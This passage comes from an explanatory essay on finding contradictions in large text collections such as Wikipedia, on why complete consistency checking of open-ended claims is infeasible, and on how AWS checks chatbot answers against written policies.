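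This is encouraging but limited evidence. Only eight editors took part, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several inconsistencies. The 64.7% is also based on what the editors reported, and there is no separate figure for how many of those reports were correct. One editor was impressed to see 126 inconsistencies flagged within a few minutes, while another was annoyed by how often the tool was wrong.

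The tool does the part of the work that people find difficult. In early trials, Semnani and colleagues noticed that people were good at judging whether two passages conflict but slow to find the passages. One of the editors likewise said that finding articles with overlapping information was one of the harder parts of working without the tool.

### Finding out which side is wrong

Semnani and colleagues expect editors to correct contradictions by consulting the original sources. The paper's main example, the wrong date for the Duke of Châtellerault, was still in Wikipedia when Bayer reviewed the paper in December 2025. Stanford's follow-up website, *Help Improve Wikipedia*, invites volunteers to check what the system flags, and the research team then submits the corrections.

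Bayer, a Wikipedia editor since 2003, had meanwhile tried a broader search for errors. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (2025), he describes asking ChatGPT 5 every day for a month to find at least one error in that day's featured article. Only 0.1% of articles have featured status. He checked each reported error himself.

One of them was an internal contradiction in the article on 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, which gave the building 67 floors in its introduction and 70 in its summary box. Outside sources gave 67 or 66, which was enough to reject 70 but not to settle the exact number. The article's editing history showed that an apparent vandal had entered 70 in 2020.

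Bayer found real errors in 28 of the 31 articles, and finding many of them required comparison with outside sources. For example, the biography of the historian Jozo Tomasevich claimed that the Pelješac peninsula in Croatia had no roads until 1946. ChatGPT pointed to a road from Napoleon's time, and the article's cited source also mentioned early roads there. A search for contradictions within Wikipedia would have caught this error only if another article had mentioned those roads.

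Bayer could not settle every case from the sources. The article on the actor Chris Pratt reported that a magazine had ranked him second on its 2014 list of the sexiest men alive. A normally reliable news outlet supported this, but the magazine apparently doesn't number its list, so Bayer left the question open. ChatGPT also reported errors that didn't exist. For example, it wrongly flagged the sales figure for the game Terraria as unsupported by the cited news story. Asking for "at least one error" probably encouraged this.

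### Later searches in other collections

Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026), in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, compared Wikipedia with its sister database of facts, Wikidata. They collected 2,870 questions with answers from Wikipedia, mostly from its tables. A language model translated each question into a database query, and a program compared the result with Wikipedia's answer. With the largest of three models, the two answers differed in 61.4% of the analysed cases where Wikidata returned a result.

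Most of these differences have not been shown to be contradictions. In 20.7% of cases, one side was more detailed, for instance giving a full date instead of a year. In another 2.0%, each answer had been right at a different time. For example, the last episode of the television series *Designated Survivor* was in 2018 until a renewal moved the finale to 2019. The remaining 38.7% include both real conflicts and differences caused by faulty queries. The smallest model produced differences in 68.4% of its cases, although Wikipedia and Wikidata were the same for all three models, so faulty queries probably caused some of these differences.

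Searches of large collections usually examine only some pairs of claims, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of claims. *No More Free Lunch* (2026) notes this growth for a test on medical abstracts, in which one pair links smoking with both a lower and a higher risk of the same kidney cancer. To check how much a search might miss by skipping pairs, *CaseFacts* (2026) sampled pairs of claims from different court cases at every level of similarity. Contradictions were concentrated among the most similar pairs, so the project could skip the less similar pairs and still find most contradictions.

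*Privacy Washing* (2026) looked for contradictions within the privacy policies of 238 companies. Automatic filters passed 142 of them to a judging panel, which confirmed at least one contradiction for 57. That is 40% of the companies the panel judged and 24% of all 238. The 24% is a minimum because the panel did not examine the other 96 companies.

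## Why a complete check of open-ended claims is out of reach

Searches of Wikipedia, court cases and medical abstracts find contradictions, but they cannot show that none remain. Showing that would require a complete check, which reports every conflict in a set of claims and raises no false alarms. Several obstacles rule this out in an *open domain*, where claims may concern anything and nobody has a fixed vocabulary or a full list of rules. The most famous obstacles come from the theory of computation, but in practice they matter less than the difficulty of determining what a claim means. Even a complete check would miss false claims that are consistent with the rest of the set.

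### The cost of checking

A program could check whether a set of beliefs is consistent by going through every way of marking the basic claims true or false until it finds one that makes all the beliefs true. There are 2^n of these *truth assignments* for n basic claims, so each extra claim doubles the number to check. In 1986 the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one assignment in the time light takes to cross a proton. It could not finish checking a set of 138 independent claims, which has about 3.5 × 10^41 assignments, in 20 billion years.

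The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives a version of this example with 140 beliefs, but wrongly describes the truth-value assignments as pairs of beliefs. 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The article also reports that some philosophers conclude full consistency is the wrong standard for people, since nobody could check for it, while others keep it as an ideal and think people reason better the closer they come to it.

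Trying every assignment is the slowest method, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Computer scientists call this problem satisfiability, or SAT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, it arises whenever someone checks a set of specifications for consistency, such as when designing a circuit board. SAT is *NP-complete*, which means a program can quickly confirm a proposed solution, but a method that always found one quickly would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem hard.

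These results concern the worst case. Modern solvers can often handle problems with millions of variables if the problems have enough structure. For example, if no bird is a fish and the solver has marked "a swallow is a bird" true, it immediately marks "a swallow is a fish" false and skips every assignment in which both are true. Most beliefs are also unrelated to each other, which reduces the work. If 140 claims fall into 14 unrelated groups of ten, trying every assignment within each group takes only 14 × 1,024 = 14,336 assignments.

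REFLEX spent almost all of its time querying its language model and very little running its solver. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, also identify language model queries as the main bottleneck. So Cherniak's number is not what limits checks of the belief sets researchers have tested so far.

### Questions that no program can always answer

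SAT treats each basic claim as a unit. First-order logic can also express "every" and "some", which most general knowledge requires. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved results implying that no program can decide, for every set of first-order statements, whether the set is consistent.

A program can work through all possible proofs, so it will eventually find a contradiction if there is one. If there is none, the search may never end, and the program cannot tell whether a contradiction lies further on. Consider these three statements:

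- Every event has an earlier event.
- If one event is earlier than a second, and the second is earlier than a third, then the first is earlier than the third.
- No event is earlier than itself.

Some sets of claims are consistent only in a world with infinitely many events, so a program that tries larger and larger finite worlds will never find one that fits them. Someone could add a special method for this case, but no collection of methods covers every case.

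This limit matters less in practice than computing time does. When the claims are about a fixed, finite list of things, such as BeliefBank's 85 test animals and plants, a claim about "every" item is shorthand for a separate claim about each one, and the problem becomes SAT again. Otherwise, a program can stop after a set time and report the result as unknown.

The usual axioms of probability are too strict a guide to how confident to be in a mathematical claim that nobody has proved or refuted, because they require the same confidence in every logical truth, including those whose proofs nobody has found. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a weaker standard in *Logical Induction*. Like Paleka and colleagues' test of forecasts, it treats probabilities as betting odds. Ordinary coherence rules out any guaranteed profit for a trader, but a *logical inductor* only has to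 prevent profits that grow without limit, and only from trading strategies that run reasonably fast and risk a limited amount.

Suppose a reasoner offers a new pair of incoherent bets every day, and each pair earns a trader 20 cents. If this continues forever, the profit grows without limit, so the reasoner fails the standard. If the reasoner stops after a million days, the trader has made $200,000, and that alone does not violate the standard.

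Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the standard and that its probabilities become coherent in the limit. The program also learns some patterns long before it can prove the individual cases. For example, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of pi is a 7. But the proofs give poor bounds on how long this takes, and they call the program "ultimately impractical". The program also relies on a separate process that keeps producing theorems, and no such process exists for facts about bridges or birthdays.

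### Conflicts among three or more claims

Suppose one document says that Ana is older than Ben, a second says that Ben is older than Cara, and a third says that Cara is older than Ana. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. A program that compares claims two at a time will miss the conflict unless it also draws conclusions from pairs of claims and compares those conclusions with the remaining claims.

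The number of checks grows quickly as the groups of claims get larger. A set of 1,000 claims contains 499,500 pairs, 166,167,000 triples and more than 41 billion groups of four. At one second per check, the pairs would take about six days and the triples more than five years. Semnani and colleagues estimate that Wikipedia contains over two billion facts, which would form about 3 × 10^18 pairs.

He and colleagues show that a conflict can involve every claim in a set, however large. For example, in a row of lamps, there could be a claim for each lamp after the first that it is in the same state as the one before it, or in the opposite state, and a last claim that the final lamp matches the first. These claims are consistent only if the number of "opposite" claims is even. Changing any one claim from "same" to "opposite" therefore changes whether the set is consistent, and if the claims conflict,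 removing any one makes the rest consistent.

The program QXR avoids checking every group of claims by asking a language model whether a whole set is consistent and then narrowing down the conflict. Suppose eight claims include the three about age, two in the first half and one in the second. Each half is consistent on its own, so the program keeps the first half as background while it searches the second for the claim that causes the conflict. It then keeps that claim and searches the first half for the other two. If the model always judges consistency correctly, the number of questions needed to find a conflict among k of n claims grows in proportion to k log n. For three claims out of 1,000, k log₂ n is about 30.

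Language models make mistakes when judging consistency, and He and colleagues note that the models' judgements can get worse as the set of claims grows. In their tests, QXR still kept many more valid claims than a model that judged everything at once. QXR is designed to delete as few claims as possible, which is not always the best way to preserve the truth. If three passages copy the same wrong date and a fourth gives the right one, deleting the fewest claims means deleting the right date.

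### False alarms

Even if a program could check every pair, most of its alarms might be false. Suppose 50 of the 499,500 pairs conflict, and the program detects 90% of those conflicts but wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs. It would find 45 conflicts and raise about 4,995 false alarms (1% of 499,450). Under 1% of its alarms would be real, even though it would judge about 99% of all pairs correctly.

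The table compares this with three possible improvements. The third row assumes that searching for the ten claims most similar to each claim leaves 10,000 pairs, including 45 of the 50 conflicts.

| Method | Real conflicts flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every pair once | 45 | 4,995 | 0.9% |
| Check every pair, then recheck the alarms independently | 41 | 50 | 45% |
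| Check only similar claims | 41 | 100 | 29% |
| Check every pair with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% | 45 | 50 | 47% |

The recheck works this well only if its errors are independent of the first check's. A model that treated a father and son as one person will probably do so again. Comparing only similar claims takes little compute, but it misses conflicts between claims that don't look alike. CLAIRE used such a search, and about half of the facts it flagged in a random sample involved real contradictions. People reviewing the results can discard the false alarms, but a program that automatically repaired every flagged conflict would often change beliefs that did not conflict.

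### Putting claims into logic

A solver needs claims in a precise form, and most sentences don't have one. In practice this is a more serious obstacle than undecidability or the amount of computation required.

Many sentences are ambiguous. "The pump must stop when the pressure falls for ten seconds" could mean that the pump stops for ten seconds or that the pressure falls for ten seconds. To find such ambiguities in medical device requirements, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, have a language model translate each requirement into logic several times. Differences between the translations suggest that the requirement is ambiguous. But if the model misreads a sentence the same way every time, the translations agree and the method misses the problem.

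Ambiguity also affects tests of translation into logic. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) examined existing pairs of English sentences and temporal logic formulas, found ambiguities and inconsistencies, and removed 48% of the data. Its system then correctly translated 96% and 100% of the sentences in the two most strictly filtered sets. Current models can therefore translate clear sentences of this kind, but an ambiguous sentence has no single correct translation.

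A solver also cannot confirm that a translation from English into logic is right. It can reject a formula that is contradictory or trivially true, but it cannot establish that the formula means what the writer intended (*NeuroNL2LTL*, 2026). In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a formula back into English and then into logic again, and test whether the two formulas are equivalent. Equivalence is evidence of a faithful translation, but both formulas can contain the same misreading.

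Contradictions are also hard to identify because people usually leave out the time a claim refers to. "The bridge is closed" and "the bridge is open" conflict only if they refer to the same moment. CLAIRE raised some of its false alarms for this reason. A program can attach a date to every claim, but it often has to estimate the date from the surrounding text.

Claims that use vague words can conflict even though each seems acceptable. Someone 190 centimetres tall is tall, and someone 150 centimetres tall is not. It also seems that a person one millimetre shorter than a tall person is still tall. But applying this rule 400 times, starting from the taller person, implies that the shorter person is tall too. Choosing an exact boundary, say 180 centimetres, removes the contradiction, but the boundary is arbitrary. A checker that uses it will report conflicts between the claims of people who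 only draw the line in different places.

Exceptions limit which errors a consistency check can find. The rule "Every bird can fly" conflicts with the fact that penguins cannot. "Birds can usually fly" allows for penguins, but it also allows the false claim that swallows cannot fly. A person can list the exceptions to a short set of rules, but not to everything people know about birds. BeliefBank instead penalized each broken rule, which allows exceptions but can lead the system to conclude that a rat is a cat.

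Finally, many claims conflict only once someone adds knowledge that neither of them states. A program will find no contradiction between "Mozart died in 1791" and "Mozart attended a concert in 1800" unless it also has the rule that nobody attends concerts after dying. Cyc's staff spent decades writing down such knowledge and still had to divide it into separate contexts. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to translate the steps of a language model's reasoning into logic and identify the premises behind them. The hidden premises can then be inspected, but the program still has to find the right ones. Missing rules were also one of the main causes of REFLEX's errors.

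### Falsehoods that contradict nothing

Even a program with every rule and a perfect translation of every claim would accept a wrong birthday if none of its other beliefs depended on the date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to give the date only if known, and got three different wrong dates. Repeating the question exposes this error, but a system that asked only once and stored the answer would hold a false belief consistent with all its others.

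Kalai and colleagues call such facts *arbitrary*, because no pattern connects them to other facts. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help anyone work out the next person's. They prove a lower limit on errors for models that learn from error-free text containing arbitrary facts. With probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

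N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that answer a question found nowhere else in the training data, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text. With 100 million examples about birthdays, 20% of them about people who appear only once, and 364 wrong alternatives for each birthday, the limit is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% minus δ.

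The share s indicates how much the training text leaves out. If many people appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model can only guess their birthdays. Alan Turing devised the underlying estimate, which uses the share of things seen once to predict how often something new will turn up.

The limit applies to models that have just finished pretraining, for which δ tends to be small. A model that answers "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact can avoid these errors, but its δ is large. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view that all language models must produce falsehoods. They recommend tests that stop rewarding guesses, which addresses isolated falsehoods in a way that comparing beliefs cannot.

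Invented citations can be equally hard to catch. A made-up article by a real author in a real journal contradicts nothing the system believes unless it has a complete list of the journal's articles. But Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that these errors need a different explanation, because references to real publications tend to appear more than once in training data. Asking several models can help. When Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong. Since only one title can be right, the disagreement proved that at least two were false, but it could not show what the real title was.

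Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a program could detect false output if it learned only from true statements. In their setting, the program has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. It receives the true statements of the actual world one at a time, and must eventually settle on the correct answer about whether a language model ever produces a false statement.

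Suppose a model outputs the claim that every town in an endless list has a library. Either this is true, or only the first n towns have one, for some unknown n. If a program checks towns 1 to 1,000 and finds a library in each, it has found no contradiction, but the libraries may stop there. The same is true after any number of towns, so the program risks being wrong whenever it accepts the claim. If it never accepts the claim, it fails when every town does have a library. A single statement labelled false, such as "town 1,001 has a library", would show that the claim is false.

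Karbasi and colleagues prove that a program shown only true statements can learn to detect false ones only if it could also work out which world it is in, which is usually impossible. It can do so in some cases, such as when the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number, because the smallest multiple shown so far eventually equals that number. The paper wrongly lists this case as impossible. If the program is also shown false statements labelled as false, detection is always possible in the limit.

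Neither result translates directly into practice. The negative one requires the program to be right about every possible world, while a useful detector can make some mistakes. The positive one assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label. But the theory does explain why looking for contradictions with known truths is not enough, since a false claim about something those truths don't cover won't contradict them.

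### Checking against a written policy

These obstacles are smaller when claims concern only a limited set of written rules. Amazon Web Services sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a document such as a refund policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works.

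1. Translate the policy. A language model turns the document into variables and logical rules, which people can inspect, test and correct.
2. Translate the answer. Several language models separately turn the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. By default, the service accepts a translation only if they all agree.
3. Check the conclusion. A solver determines whether the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises ("valid"), contradicts them ("invalid"), or does neither ("satisfiable").

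In one example, a park charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies to the "final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks about visiting in the low season, and a chatbot answers that this is not enough. The ordinary calculation, (0.6 × $37.50 + $10) × 1.1 = $35.75, supports the chatbot.

But the park also sells credits for 60 cents each, which count as a dollar towards admission. Anyone who uses them gets only 25% off, so the fee rises to $38.125. The visitor can cover $15 of that with credits that cost $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash. With tax, the total is $35.34, just within the budget. The solver found this possibility and returned "satisfiable", while two language models from 2025 wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

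Even this short policy is ambiguous. The solver's result is based on applying the tax to the $32.125 the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the $38.125 admission fee, the total would be $35.94, and the chatbot would be right. A person at the park has to decide which reading is correct, but can make that decision once and apply it to all future questions.

The service approves an answer only if it follows from the rules, which is a stricter test than consistency. A made-up claim that contradicts none of the rules is at best "satisfiable", so it isn't approved. The policy also determines the facts it covers, since a park's fee is whatever its rules set, whereas an encyclopedia can be wrong about the height of a mountain.

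AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. The figure above 99% in An and colleagues' paper is *soundness*, which they define as 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. The table gives some of their results on the ConditionalQA-logic test. Its last row shows an imaginary system that never approves anything.

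| | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Share of valid answers approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 42.4% |
| The service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking as the judge | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 67.0% |
| Approving nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 33.0% |

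The service made few wrong approvals mainly because it approved few answers. When it did approve an answer, it was right 94.4% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the language model alone. An and colleagues designed it for companies that fear a wrong approval far more than an unnecessary review, and such companies might still prefer it. But it missed about 85% of the valid answers on this test, so soundness does not measure how accurately it detects correct answers.

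An approval also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may find the claim valid.
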